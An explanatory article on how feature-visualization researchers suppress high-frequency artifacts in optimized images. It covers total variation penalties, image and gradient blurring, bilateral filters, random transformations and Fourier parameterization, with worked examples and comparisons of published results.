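# Frequency penalization in neural network feature visualization

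## Why optimized images fill with high-frequency patterns

Feature visualization is a way to study a neural network by making an image that shows what some part of it responds to. The part may be a single unit, a channel (one filter applied at every position in the image), a whole layer, or the output for a class such as "bell pepper". The usual method starts from random pixels and adjusts them gradually until the chosen part responds strongly. Without further constraints, the image fills with fine, grainy patterns that activate the network but that people cannot interpret. Frequency penalization techniques suppress these patterns, either by penalizing fine detail or by smoothing the image repeatedly as it forms.

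Researchers also search photograph collections for the pictures that activate a unit most strongly. But if a unit fires for a photograph of a bird on a branch, they can't tell from the photograph whether it is responding to the bird or the branch, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, give much the same reason for building an image from scratch: it separates what causes a response from what merely tends to accompany the cause.

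### Changing the image and not the network

Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. Activation maximization holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the term. They drew every pixel at random, computed the gradient of one unit's activation with respect to the image, moved the image a small step along that gradient, and repeated until the activation had nearly stopped rising. The gradient here is a list with one number per pixel: how fast the activation would rise if that pixel alone became brighter. In symbols,

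$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a$ is the activation and $\epsilon$ is the step size.

For many units this search could go on forever, since larger pixel values often give a larger activation. Erhan and colleagues therefore rescaled the image after each step to the average overall size of the training images. Later methods commonly replace that hard limit with a price, and look for the image that maximizes

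$$a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

Here $R$ is the regularizer, a number that grows as the image departs from what the researcher wants, and $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search will give up to lower it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this form to draw whole classes. Their $a$ was the network's score for a class, and their $R$ was the sum of the squared pixel values. (They began from an all-zero image, so random noise is the customary start but not a necessary one.)

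### Spatial frequency in a row of pixels

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image. Take a row of four pixels with brightness 9, 5, 3 and 3. It is the sum of four simpler rows:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × constant | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 × cosine wave | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 × sine wave | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 × alternating wave | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
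| Sum | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The multipliers 5, 3, 1 and 1 are the row's Fourier coefficients. The constant has frequency zero. The cosine and sine each complete one cycle over the four pixels, and they add up to a single wave with a magnitude of about 3.2 (the square root of 3² + 1²). The wave's phase, or position, puts its crest about a fifth of a pixel to the right of pixel 1. The alternating wave flips at every pixel, which is the highest frequency a row of pixels can hold. In a full image, the waves run in all directions, and the pixel-by-pixel checkerboard has the highest frequency. Most of a photograph's strength is in the low frequencies, but sharp edges and fine textures need the high ones too.

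*Notes on Fourier Analysis* (Fleet and Jepson, 2005) describes the Fourier transform as an orthogonal change of basis, meaning that it expresses the same image in different coordinates. The sum of squared pixel values therefore equals, up to a fixed scale, the sum of squared Fourier magnitudes. Simonyan and colleagues penalized the sum of squared pixel values, so their penalty weights every frequency equally. For example, the flat row 1, 1, 1, 1 and the alternating row 1, −1, 1, −1 both receive a penalty of 4. The penalty limits contrast but does not favor smooth shapes over grain.

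### What the search finds without constraints

Olah and colleagues ran activation maximization on GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Without a regularizer, they got an image full of noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns that the network still responded to strongly. Carefully tuning the step size did not remove the noise. After enough steps, some of what the unit detects tends to appear as well, but the noise dominates the image. Nguyen and colleagues show the same thing for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, another ImageNet classifier. The network labels the final image a bell pepper, though no person would.

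The problem persists with newer networks and targets. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that optimizing an image only for similarity to a concept activation vector, a direction in a network's activations that represents a concept such as "boat" or "cat", often yields high-frequency artifacts. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied feature visualization to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, optimizing the compressed representation it works in rather than pixels. In their calibration runs, every channel collapsed into high-frequency noise unless they started from an image that already looked plausible.

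These images are the product of successful optimization. One of the channels that Szokalski and Modrzejewski studied normally peaks at an activation between 2.5 and 3.5. Optimization drove it to 11.7, yet at two of the three stages of image generation they examined, the resulting pictures were noise that changed with the random seed. This could happen because the objective did not require the image to resemble anything the network would encounter in use.

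This is why Olah and colleagues connect the grain to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to mislead a network. The procedure is nearly identical except for the starting point. Gradient ascent from a photograph of a school bus can produce an image that still looks like a school bus but that the network labels "ostrich". It tends to produce what Nguyen and colleagues call a fooling example, which doesn't look like anything, when it starts from random pixels. Olah and colleagues say only that the two phenomena seem closely related, and they do not prove that one mechanism produces both.

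### Checkerboards in the gradient

Part of the cause is how image networks shrink their input. A convolution slides a small filter, a grid of weights, across the image and outputs a weighted sum at each stop. The stride is the distance between stops, so a stride of two roughly halves the width of the output. Pooling layers also shrink the image by keeping only the largest value (max pooling) or the mean (average pooling) of each small window. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient by working through the layers in reverse. For each pixel, it sums the contributions from every output that used that pixel.

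Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, explain why that total can be uneven. Consider a row of seven pixels and a filter three pixels wide, with all its weights equal to one, that moves two pixels at a time:

$$y_1 = x_1 + x_2 + x_3, \qquad y_2 = x_3 + x_4 + x_5, \qquad y_3 = x_5 + x_6 + x_7$$

Pixels 3 and 5 each feed two outputs, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 feed only one. Suppose the rest of the network sends back a gradient of 1 to each of the three outputs. Away from the ends of the row, the pixels then receive gradients of 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, which is a constant 1.5 plus an alternating wave of amplitude 0.5. A uniform gradient at the outputs therefore produces a pattern of the highest possible frequency at the pixels.

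Gradient ascent then adds this pattern to the image at every step. With a step size of 0.1, and if the gradient from above stayed at 1, a hundred steps would brighten the singly covered pixels by 10 and the doubly covered ones by 20. In two dimensions, the unevenness along rows and columns multiplies, so some pixels receive four times the gradient of others, in a checkerboard pattern. Successive layers of this kind can cancel one another's patterns, but more often they compound them, at a range of scales.

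Real filters have unequal weights. In principle, training could find weights that even out the coverage, but Odena and colleagues found that networks struggle to do this in practice. Unequal weights can also make the gradient uneven when the filter's width divides evenly by the stride. For example, a filter two pixels wide with weights 1 and 0, moving two pixels at a time, covers every pixel exactly once but produces the gradient pattern 1, 0, 1, 0.

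Max pooling adds a less regular high-frequency pattern. Only the largest value in each window reaches the output, so that position receives the whole gradient and the others receive zero. If the windows are (3, 5) and (4, 1) and each has an upstream gradient of 1, the four inputs receive gradients of 0, 1, 1 and 0, whereas average pooling would give each input one half. Odena and colleagues saw disorganized high-frequency noise alongside the checkerboards in their optimized images and believed max pooling caused it.

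Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, later tested the idea by measuring the gradient's high-frequency power at each layer of ResNet50, a convolutional classifier. The power jumped where the network shrinks its input. An untrained copy with random weights showed much the same pattern, which suggests that the cause is the architecture rather than training. When they replaced max pooling and strided convolutions with average pooling, the high-frequency power fell markedly, though some remained. In a second network, VGG16, max pooling with a stride of one added less high-frequency power than with a stride of two, but increasing the stride from two to four made little difference.

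This is good evidence about gradients but weaker evidence about visualizations, because Muzellec and colleagues studied saliency maps, which use the gradient at a given photograph to mark the pixels that matter for the network's answer. They did not follow an image through thousands of optimization steps to find out how much of its final grain comes from pooling and striding. The evidence is also weaker for vision transformers, which process an image in patches. Filtering the gradient helped less in these models, and the researchers suspect that something different may be happening in them.

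In early work, Erhan and colleagues reported interpretable patterns even for units in the third layer of networks that had no strided convolutions or pooling. This is consistent with the account, but their images were at most 28 pixels wide, so the comparison is weak evidence.

### Why the account is only partial

Olah and colleagues call strided convolutions and pooling "an important part" of the story but write, "We don't fully understand why these high frequency patterns form". The checkerboards cannot explain one result of an older experiment that used no gradient. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for high-scoring images by artificial evolution, mutating pixels at random and keeping whatever raised the network's confidence in a class. For 45 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, this produced images that resembled television static, yet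 the network assigned them to the class with at least 99% confidence. The method partly explains the static look, since it began from random pixels and mutated them independently, but it does not explain the network's confidence.

Their leading hypothesis is that a classifier learns to draw boundaries between classes, not to judge whether an input looks like a photograph. In a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, the region on the "lion" side of the boundary can be vastly larger than the part that photographs of lions occupy, and a point deep inside that region can score very high while looking like nothing recognizable. If this is right, unreadable images with strong responses exist regardless of the search method, and the uneven gradient helps explain why gradient ascent so often finds the grainy ones. Odena and colleagues also suggest that pixels with an outsized gradient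 might make a network easier to fool with small changes, but they did not investigate this.

### Three families of remedy

Without a complete explanation for the high-frequency patterns, researchers mostly tried to suppress them. Olah and colleagues place the remedies on a scale from no regularization to real dataset photographs, with three families in between. Frequency penalization reduces fine detail directly, by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation) or blurring the image at each step. Transformation robustness randomly shifts, scales or rotates the image before each step, so that the search favours only patterns that still excite the unit after such changes. Learned priors use a learned model of what real images look like to keep the search among realistic pictures.

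Some researchers smooth the gradient instead of the image, which slows the growth of high frequencies but still lets them build up if the gradient keeps pointing that way. Olah and colleagues class this separately as preconditioning, which rescales the search without changing the objective, and they doubt that it counts as a regularizer. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, however, lists blurring the gradient alongside total variation and blurring the image.

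## How total variation and blurring suppress high frequencies

Total variation adds a penalty to the objective, while blurring smooths the image directly during optimization. Even so, one common version of total variation amounts to a small, repeated blur.

### A cost for differences between neighbours

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, brought total variation to this field for a related task, inversion. Starting from noise, they searched for an image that gives a network the same activations as a chosen photograph. Their penalty is

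$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left( (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \right)^{\beta/2}$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. The formula compares each pixel with the one to its right and the one below it. The exponent $\beta$ sets how heavily large differences count. For a colour image, they add up the penalties for the separate colour channels.

In a single row of pixels, the penalty is just the sum of the jumps between neighbours, each raised to the power $\beta$:

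| Row | Jumps | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge: 0, 1 | One jump of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp: 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1 | Four jumps of ¼ | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| Grain: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | Eight jumps of 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Grain gets a high penalty at every exponent because its brightness keeps rising and falling. The penalty on edges depends on the exponent. At $\beta = 1$, only the total rise and fall matters, so an abrupt edge is penalized no more than a gradual ramp. At $\beta = 2$, the edge's penalty is four times the ramp's, and the search can lower it by softening the edge.

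The exponent also changes how heavily faint grain is penalized. Eight alternating jumps of 0.1 add 0.8 to the penalty at $\beta = 1$, nearly as much as a full edge, but only 0.08 at $\beta = 2$. The quadratic version therefore penalizes strong edges heavily and weak noise fairly lightly. At $\beta = 1$, the penalty pushes every jump toward zero equally hard, whatever its size. Small differences tend to vanish completely, while large ones can survive if the network responds to them, which favours flat patches with sharp borders.

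### Spikes and the choice of exponent

Although $\beta = 1$ looks like the better choice on this arithmetic, it produced isolated "spikes" in the image when Mahendran and Vedaldi used it to invert a layer of a convolutional network. They attributed the spikes to subsampling, which max pooling also causes. With subsampling, the network's activations constrain the image strongly at scattered points but only weakly at the pixels in between. Along a line between two such points, the penalty with $\beta = 1$ is the same however abruptly the brightness changes. In two dimensions, the penalty is lowest when the whole change falls on a boundary with a small perimeter, and a single pixel has the smallest perimeter.

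Suppose the activations require one pixel to be brighter than its flat surroundings by 1. At $\beta = 1$, raising that pixel alone gives a total variation penalty of about 3.4, while also raising its four nearest neighbours by ¼ to make a soft mound gives about 4.7. At $\beta = 2$, the mound has the lower penalty, 3 compared with 4 for the lone pixel.

Mahendran and Vedaldi removed the spikes by setting the exponent $\beta$ to 2, but this washed out the image. They note that an exponent below 1 would better match the brightness differences in real photographs but makes the spikes worse. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2016), they extended the method to activation maximization and found that $\beta = 1.5$ also removes the spikes, again with some blur, but they kept 2 as the default. They also scaled the penalty so that a reasonable image scores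 around 1, which let them use nearly the same settings for very different networks and layers.

In a footnote, they correct their earlier terminology, noting that at $\beta = 2$ the penalty is "actually the quadratic norm" and not total variation in the strict sense. The name is still used for both the $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$ penalties. For example, TensorFlow's *total variation* function adds up absolute differences, which is the $\beta = 1$ penalty. Two researchers who both report a "TV penalty" may therefore have used penalties that treat edges quite differently.

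### Why the quadratic penalty is a blur

For a single row, the quadratic penalty is the sum of $(x_{j+1} - x_j)^2$. Its gradient at pixel $j$ is $2(2x_j - x_{j-1} - x_{j+1})$, which is large when the pixel differs from the average of its two neighbours. A small step against this gradient replaces the pixel with

$$a\,x_{j-1} + (1 - 2a)\,x_j + a\,x_{j+1}$$

where $a$ is twice the step size times the weight of the penalty. This is a three-pixel blur: each pixel keeps most of its own value and takes a little from either side.

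The effect on a wave is simple. Let $\omega$ be the wave's angular frequency, the angle by which it advances from one pixel to the next. The two neighbours of any point on the wave add up to $2\cos\omega$ times the value at that point, so the blur multiplies the whole wave by

$$1 - 2a + 2a\cos\omega = 1 - 4a\sin^2(\omega/2)$$

The wave keeps its position and wavelength and loses only strength. With $a = 0.1$, the losses are:

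| Wavelength | Multiplier per step | Left after ten steps | Level under a constant push of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels (alternating) | 0.60 | 0.6% | 2.5 |
| 4 pixels | 0.80 | 11% | 5 |
| 8 pixels | 0.94 | 55% | 17 |
| 32 pixels | 0.996 | 96% | 260 |

Ten steps nearly erase the alternating pattern, the one-row version of a checkerboard, but leave more than half of the eight-pixel wave. In a full image, the penalty acts along both rows and columns, so a checkerboard shrinks faster, to a fifth of its strength at each step.

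During optimization, however, the network's gradient keeps adding grain back. The last column of the table shows where each wave levels off if the gradient adds 1 unit of it at every step. Grain levels off early but does not disappear, while broad shapes can keep growing for a long time. In the seven-pixel example of uneven filter coverage, the gradient added 0.05 of the alternating wave per step. Without a penalty, the wave would reach 5 after a hundred steps, but with this penalty it levels off at 0.125.

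A uniformly bright image has no differences between neighbouring pixels, so the penalty doesn't stop overall brightness from growing too large. This is one reason Mahendran and Vedaldi combined total variation with a second regularizer that keeps pixel values within a normal range.

*Feature Visualization* says that blurring an image at each step is equivalent to penalizing its squared Fourier coefficients, scaled by frequency, and the same calculation explains why. Apart from effects at the ends of the row, the sum of squared differences between adjacent pixels equals the sum of squared Fourier magnitudes, each weighted by $4\sin^2(\omega/2)$. This weight is 0 for a constant, about 0.6 for an eight-pixel wave and 4 for the alternating wave, whereas Simonyan and colleagues' penalty weights all frequencies equally.

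A Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its surroundings, using weights that fall off along a bell curve. Like other blurs, it multiplies each wave by a fixed factor, and the equivalent penalty weights each wave by the share that the blur removes. Total variation with $\beta = 1$ has no equivalent blur of this kind. Its pull does not grow with the size of a jump, so it cannot act on each wave separately.

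### Blurring as an operation

In their 2014 work on fooling images, Nguyen and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur with a radius of 0.3 directly to the image after every gradient ascent step to make the results more recognizable. They also shrank all pixel values by 0.1% per step and set the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero.

Applying a blur this narrow once has little effect. If 0.3 pixels is the standard deviation of the bell curve, and the filter weights each pixel by the curve's height there, a neighbouring pixel gets a weight of only about 0.4%. One application then removes about 1.5% of an alternating pattern, but three hundred applications remove about 99%.

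In a further run, Nguyen and colleagues blurred slightly more strongly and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of the gradient step. The lower learning rate by itself increases the regularization, because the share of each wave that a separate blur removes does not depend on the step size. Halving the learning rate halves what the network adds between blurs, which has the same effect on the balance as doubling the penalty. If the penalty is in the objective instead, a smaller step shrinks the contributions of the network and the penalty equally, so their balance stays the same.

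With regularization, many classes never reached 99% confidence, though Nguyen and colleagues found some of the images clearer. The lower scores don't necessarily mean the method failed, because real photographs also tend to score below 99%. On 50,000 of them, the same network's median confidence was 60.3%, and 86.7% on those it classified correctly. Unregularized gradient ascent had produced scores above 99.99%, well above what real photographs usually get.

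Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, put this approach in a general form:

$$x \leftarrow r\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $r$ is any operation that returns a slightly more regular image. This is more general than a penalty, because $r$ need not be the gradient of anything. They used four such operations: shrinking all pixel values, Gaussian blurring, zeroing the faintest pixels, and zeroing the pixels that contribute least to the activation. Blurring took the most computation, so they did it only every few steps. This loses little, because a single wider Gaussian blur has the same effect as several narrow ones.

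They tentatively suggested another reason why the gradient is biased towards fine detail. In the first layer of the networks they examined, the five filters tuned to the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, while the five tuned to the highest had an average of 5.4. To use both, the second layer may need larger weights on the high-frequency filters, which would amplify high frequencies when the gradient passes back down. If they are right, blurring partly corrects an imbalance caused by the network's learned weights as well as by pooling and striding.

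To find settings that work well together, Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations and picked out four:

| Shrinkage per step | Blur width (every 4 steps) | Faintest pixels zeroed | Least-contributing pixels zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 50% | None |
| 30% | No blur | 20% | None |
| 0.01% | 1.0 | None | None |
| None | 0.5 | None | 90% |

They judged the third row the best single choice. It has the widest blur, almost no shrinkage, and no zeroing, which suggests that suppressing high frequencies contributed most to the quality of the images. The second row, the only one without blurring, produced images with visible high-frequency patterns. This evidence is informal because they compared the results by eye and hand-picked many of the published images. They also recommend viewing all four styles together, because each shows something different about the unit.

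### Combining and scheduling the penalties

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, objected that Gaussian blurring makes images too blurry. They returned to total variation in its edge-preserving form, but took it out of the objective. Each iteration first changes the image to raise the activation, then runs a second optimization for 100 steps to find an image close to the current one but with low total variation. They found this more flexible than a single combined objective and thought the results slightly better. It may also leave less room for spikes, because the second optimization ties every pixel, rather than just a scattered few, to the current image.

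The researchers found that total variation alone gave fairly good images, and that adding random shifts of the image did not improve them. Gaussian blurring matched total variation only when combined with random shifts and a blur radius that shrank during optimization. Early on, smoothing steers the search toward images with more coherent large-scale structure, but at the end it only blurs the result. Starting with strong smoothing and then weakening it keeps most of the benefit and avoids much of the blur. These comparisons, too, rest on the researchers' own judgement of the images.

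Lucid, the open-source library that accompanies *Feature Visualization*, includes example code that combines three penalties. The code optimizes the pixels of a 64-by-64 image for one channel of GoogLeNet over 2,048 steps, without random transformations. It subtracts three terms from the channel's activation: total variation (weight 0.25), a blurring term (weight 1.0), and a penalty on absolute distance from the value 0.5 (weight 0.05). Because all three are active at once, the resulting images don't show how much each penalty contributes.

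### The cost to edges and textures

The main objection to these methods is that some of the high frequencies they suppress may belong to real features that the network detects. Edges, fur, feathers and woven cloth all contain high frequencies, and *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that frequency penalties discourage legitimate features like edges along with the noise. A blur weakens each wave according to its frequency, whether the wave belongs to an edge or to noise.

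Ten steps of the three-pixel blur, which leave 0.6% of an alternating pattern, also turn a sharp edge of height 1 into a slope whose largest jump between neighboring pixels is about 0.29. The network's gradient can rebuild the edge only if the unit responds to it strongly enough to offset the blur. Total variation with $\beta = 1$ largely preserves isolated edges but suppresses texture, because a stripe pattern that alternates at every pixel receives exactly the same penalty as grain of the same contrast.

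One partial reply is the bilateral filter, which Tomasi and Manduchi (1998), in *Bilateral Filtering for Gray and Color Images*, developed for ordinary image processing. An ordinary Gaussian blur weights each neighbour by its distance. The bilateral filter also weights it by how similar its brightness or colour is:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_d^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\right)$$

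Here $d$ is the distance between the two pixels, $\Delta$ is the difference in their values, and $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_r$ set how quickly each weight falls off. The filter then divides the weights by their total so they add up to one.

Tomasi and Manduchi demonstrate the bilateral filter on an edge of 100 grey levels with random noise of about 10 levels, using $\sigma_r = 50$. A neighbour on the same side of the edge that differs by 10 levels keeps 98% of its distance-based weight, while a neighbour across the edge that differs by 100 levels keeps about 14%. The filter therefore averages out the noise on each side but hardly mixes the two sides.

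The bilateral filter does not preserve fine texture. In one of Tomasi and Manduchi's photographs, the outlines of two onions stay crisp but the fine texture of their surfaces disappears. The similarity weight can also preserve unwanted grain. If grain has already grown to a contrast well above $\sigma_r$, the filter treats the bright and dark pixels as lying on opposite sides of an edge and leaves much of the pattern in place. In feature visualization, the filter therefore has to remove grain while it is still faint, which is a reason to apply it throughout the optimization.

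In 2016, Tyka's *Class visualization with bilateral filters* used bilateral filtering to draw GoogLeNet classes such as "tarantula", "pelican" and "artichoke". Tyka valued it for removing noise while preserving edges, and credited Audun Øygard and Kyle McDonald with earlier use of filters such as Gaussian blurs for the same purpose. His post is a gallery without a controlled comparison, and he also shifted the image randomly during optimization, so the pictures don't isolate the filter's effect. *Feature Visualization* describes the improvement over plain blurring as slight.

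Even a filter that separated edges from noise perfectly would not ensure that an image shows a whole object. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues point out that hand-designed regularizers of this kind match only the local statistics of natural images. An image for the "bell pepper" output may be smooth and have plausible edges, yet show scattered pieces of several peppers instead of one whole pepper. Total variation compares only adjacent pixels, so it cannot favour a whole pepper over realistic fragments.

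Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found in 2016 that very strong smoothing often produces a single, centred object instead of duplicate fragments, but the object is blurry. To sharpen it without bringing the fragments back, they weakened the smoothing in stages and then confined the last updates mostly to the centre of the image. This reduced the number of duplicate fragments but did not guarantee a single object.

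## Random transformations and Fourier parameterization compared with penalties

Total variation and blurring discourage fine patterns whether or not the network detects them. Transformation robustness is more selective. It moves the image at random during optimization, so a pattern scores well only if it activates the network in many slightly different positions. Fourier parameterization makes high frequencies grow more slowly without changing the score.

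### Why grain loses from a one-pixel shift

Transformation robustness replaces the activation $a(x)$ with an average:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[a(\tau(x))\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a random shift, scaling or rotation, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over the transformations the researcher allows. The search usually draws one transformation per step, so it averages over them across many steps.

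Shifting the row 1, −1, 1, −1 by one pixel flips the sign of every value, so a unit that depends on the exact arrangement receives the opposite of what excites it. The same shift hardly changes a bright square 40 pixels wide, because 39 of its 40 columns still overlap the original.

Random shifts also even out checkerboard patterns in the gradient. In the seven-pixel example of uneven filter coverage, the inner pixels received gradients of 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. If half the steps shift the image by one pixel, each of these pixels receives 1.5 on average. Coarser patterns need larger shifts. Averaging over shifts of zero and one pixel leaves 92% of the amplitude of a wave with an eight-pixel period, while averaging over eight consecutive positions removes the wave.

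Random shifts act much like blurring the gradient, except when the network itself is insensitive to shifts. For example, a unit may respond to fine stripes wherever they fall because a pooling layer keeps the strongest response from several positions. A total variation penalty would discourage these stripes, but random shifts do not, because the stripes score just as well after a shift. Random shifts also do not discourage a meaningless pattern if the network happens to respond to it in every position.

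*Feature Visualization* (Olah and colleagues) reports that even a small amount of transformation seems very effective, especially when combined with a regularizer for high frequencies. Other results suggest that transformations and regularizers have overlapping effects. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found in 2016 that adding random shifts to total variation brought no improvement. Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, saw no significant improvement when they added random shifts and multiple image scales to their own smoothing methods. They suspected that repeatedly smoothing the image already provided the same benefit.

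### The 2017 recipe

For most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps of Adam, a common optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.05. They optimized rescaled Fourier coefficients with decorrelated colours. At each step, they transformed the image in this order before passing it to the network:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels to avoid artifacts at its edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
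3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop away the padding.

Scaling and rotation mostly affect the outer parts of the image, while shifting the image moves every part equally. A 5% enlargement moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by 5 pixels, and a 5-degree rotation moves it by almost 9, but neither moves the centre.

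Researchers still combine these methods in different ways. *SALVE* (2025) optimizes pixels with penalties on total variation and squared pixel values, along with random transformations. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) uses Fourier parameterization with 6-pixel shifts, rotations of up to 10 degrees, scaling of up to 10%, random colour shifts and per-pixel noise.

### Blurring the gradient

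The Fourier approach grew out of a simpler idea, which is to blur the gradient before adding it to the image:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, G * \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $G\,*$ means "blur with the filter $G$". This differs from blurring the image because, as Baust and colleagues show, each contribution passes through the filter only once. An image blur smooths everything in the picture again at every step.

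In the earlier example, a three-pixel blur applied to the image held an alternating wave at 2.5 while the network added 1 unit of it per step. If the same blur is applied to the gradient instead, the wave grows by 0.6 per step and reaches 600 after a thousand steps. Gradient blurring also doesn't remove the starting image's noise, which image blurring gradually erases.

Published accounts differ on who blurred the gradient and who blurred the image. *Feature Visualization* credits Audun Øygard's 2015 work with gradient blurring and the work of Nguyen and colleagues on fooling images with image blurring. Baust and colleagues classify them the other way round. Each classification seems to be wrong about one of the two, because Nguyen and colleagues blurred the image and Øygard appears to have done the same. His later post, *Peeking inside Convnets*, describes "blurring between gradient descent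 iterations", with a width that shrinks over time, and equates this with a smoothness prior. This is image blurring, which fits Tyka's description of Øygard's filters as image regularizers. The post only summarizes Øygard's earlier technique, so his original code would be better evidence.

### Rescaling each frequency

Blurring the gradient slows some frequencies more than others. A Fourier parameterization does this directly by optimizing a set of numbers $z$, one for each frequency, and computing the image from them:

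$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

Here $w$ holds a fixed weight for each frequency, $\odot$ multiplies each number in $z$ by its weight, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, the inverse Fourier transform, adds up the resulting waves to make the image.

The weight acts twice. Let $g$ be the gradient with respect to one of the image's Fourier coefficients. Because that coefficient equals $wz$, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $wg$. A step of plain gradient ascent changes $z$ by $\epsilon w g$, which changes the image by $w$ times as much, or $\epsilon w^2 g$. With $w = 1/f$, where $f$ is the number of cycles across the image, the speeds are:

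| Frequency | Weight | Speed under plain ascent, for equal gradients | Approximate speed under Adam, for steady gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 32 | 1/32 | 1/1024 | 1/32 |

Adam changes the ratio because it divides each number's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. A steady push of any strength therefore moves every $z$ at about the same rate, and the weight scales each frequency's change only once. Suppose the network pushes frequency 32 ten times as hard as frequency 1. Plain ascent moves frequency 32 about 1/100 as fast as frequency 1, while Adam still moves it about 1/32 as fast.

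Adam also averages recent gradients, so it takes smaller steps when they keep changing sign, as the gradients of fine patterns do under random shifts. This may help explain why Olah and colleagues got better images from combining random transformations with the Fourier parameterization than from the parameterization alone.

The weights are based on photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, but its Fourier coefficients are nearly uncorrelated and differ mainly in strength, which falls with frequency $f$ roughly as $1/f$. With these weights, equal-sized values of $z$ give an image with a photograph's usual balance of coarse and fine detail. Lucent, a PyTorch version of the Lucid library, uses this scaling by default.

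Colours need a separate correction because red, green and blue also rise and fall together in photographs. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and used a Cholesky decomposition, which factors the table of correlations into a matrix and its transpose, to build uncorrelated colour coordinates. If two colour channels have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, gradient ascent in the new coordinates turns a gradient of (1, 1) into a step of (1.9, 1.9) and a gradient of (1, −1) into a step of (0.1, −0.1). Overall brightness therefore changes 19 times as fast as the contrast between the two colours.

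### The Fourier transform alone does nothing

In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) write that optimizing in the frequency domain "inherently suppresses high-frequency artifacts". Their published algorithm does not support this, because it computes the image as $\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)$, without any weights, and updates $z$ by plain gradient ascent.

The Fourier transform is an orthogonal change of basis, so with $w = 1$ everywhere the search takes the same steps as in pixels, apart from an overall scale that the step size can absorb. Suppose a row of four pixels has the gradient 1, 2, 1, 2. With a step size of 0.1, pixel ascent adds 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2. Fourier ascent adds 0.15 times the constant wave (1, 1, 1, 1) and subtracts 0.05 times the alternating wave (1, −1, 1, −1), which gives the same change.

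If Zhu and Cangelosi ran the algorithm as printed, any suppression of high frequencies must have come from something else, most likely the algorithm's random shifts, scalings and rotations. Adam would break the equivalence, but without frequency weights it would move all frequencies at about the same speed, so it would not favour the low ones.

### Steepest ascent under a different distance

Baust and colleagues give a more general account of why filtering the gradient is legitimate. The steepest direction is the one that raises the activation most for a given distance moved, so it depends on how one measures distance between images. The ordinary gradient assumes the sum of squared pixel changes. They used a Sobolev distance, which also counts how uneven the change is. For a change $v$ to one row of pixels, its square is

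$$\sum_j v_j^2 + \gamma \sum_j (v_{j+1} - v_j)^2$$

The second sum is the quadratic smoothness penalty, applied to the step rather than to the image. The steepest direction under this distance is the ordinary gradient with each wave of frequency $\omega$ multiplied by $1/(1 + 4\gamma\sin^2(\omega/2))$. With $\gamma = 1$, this factor keeps 63% of an eight-pixel wave and 20% of a wave that alternates from pixel to pixel. A Gaussian blur that keeps 63% of the eight-pixel wave keeps less than 1% of the alternating one.

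Baust and colleagues visualized the "king crab" class of VGG19, a convolutional classifier, and got crisper detail with Sobolev filters than with Gaussian ones. Filtering only the gradient produced fine detail but no coarse structure, while filtering the image produced both.

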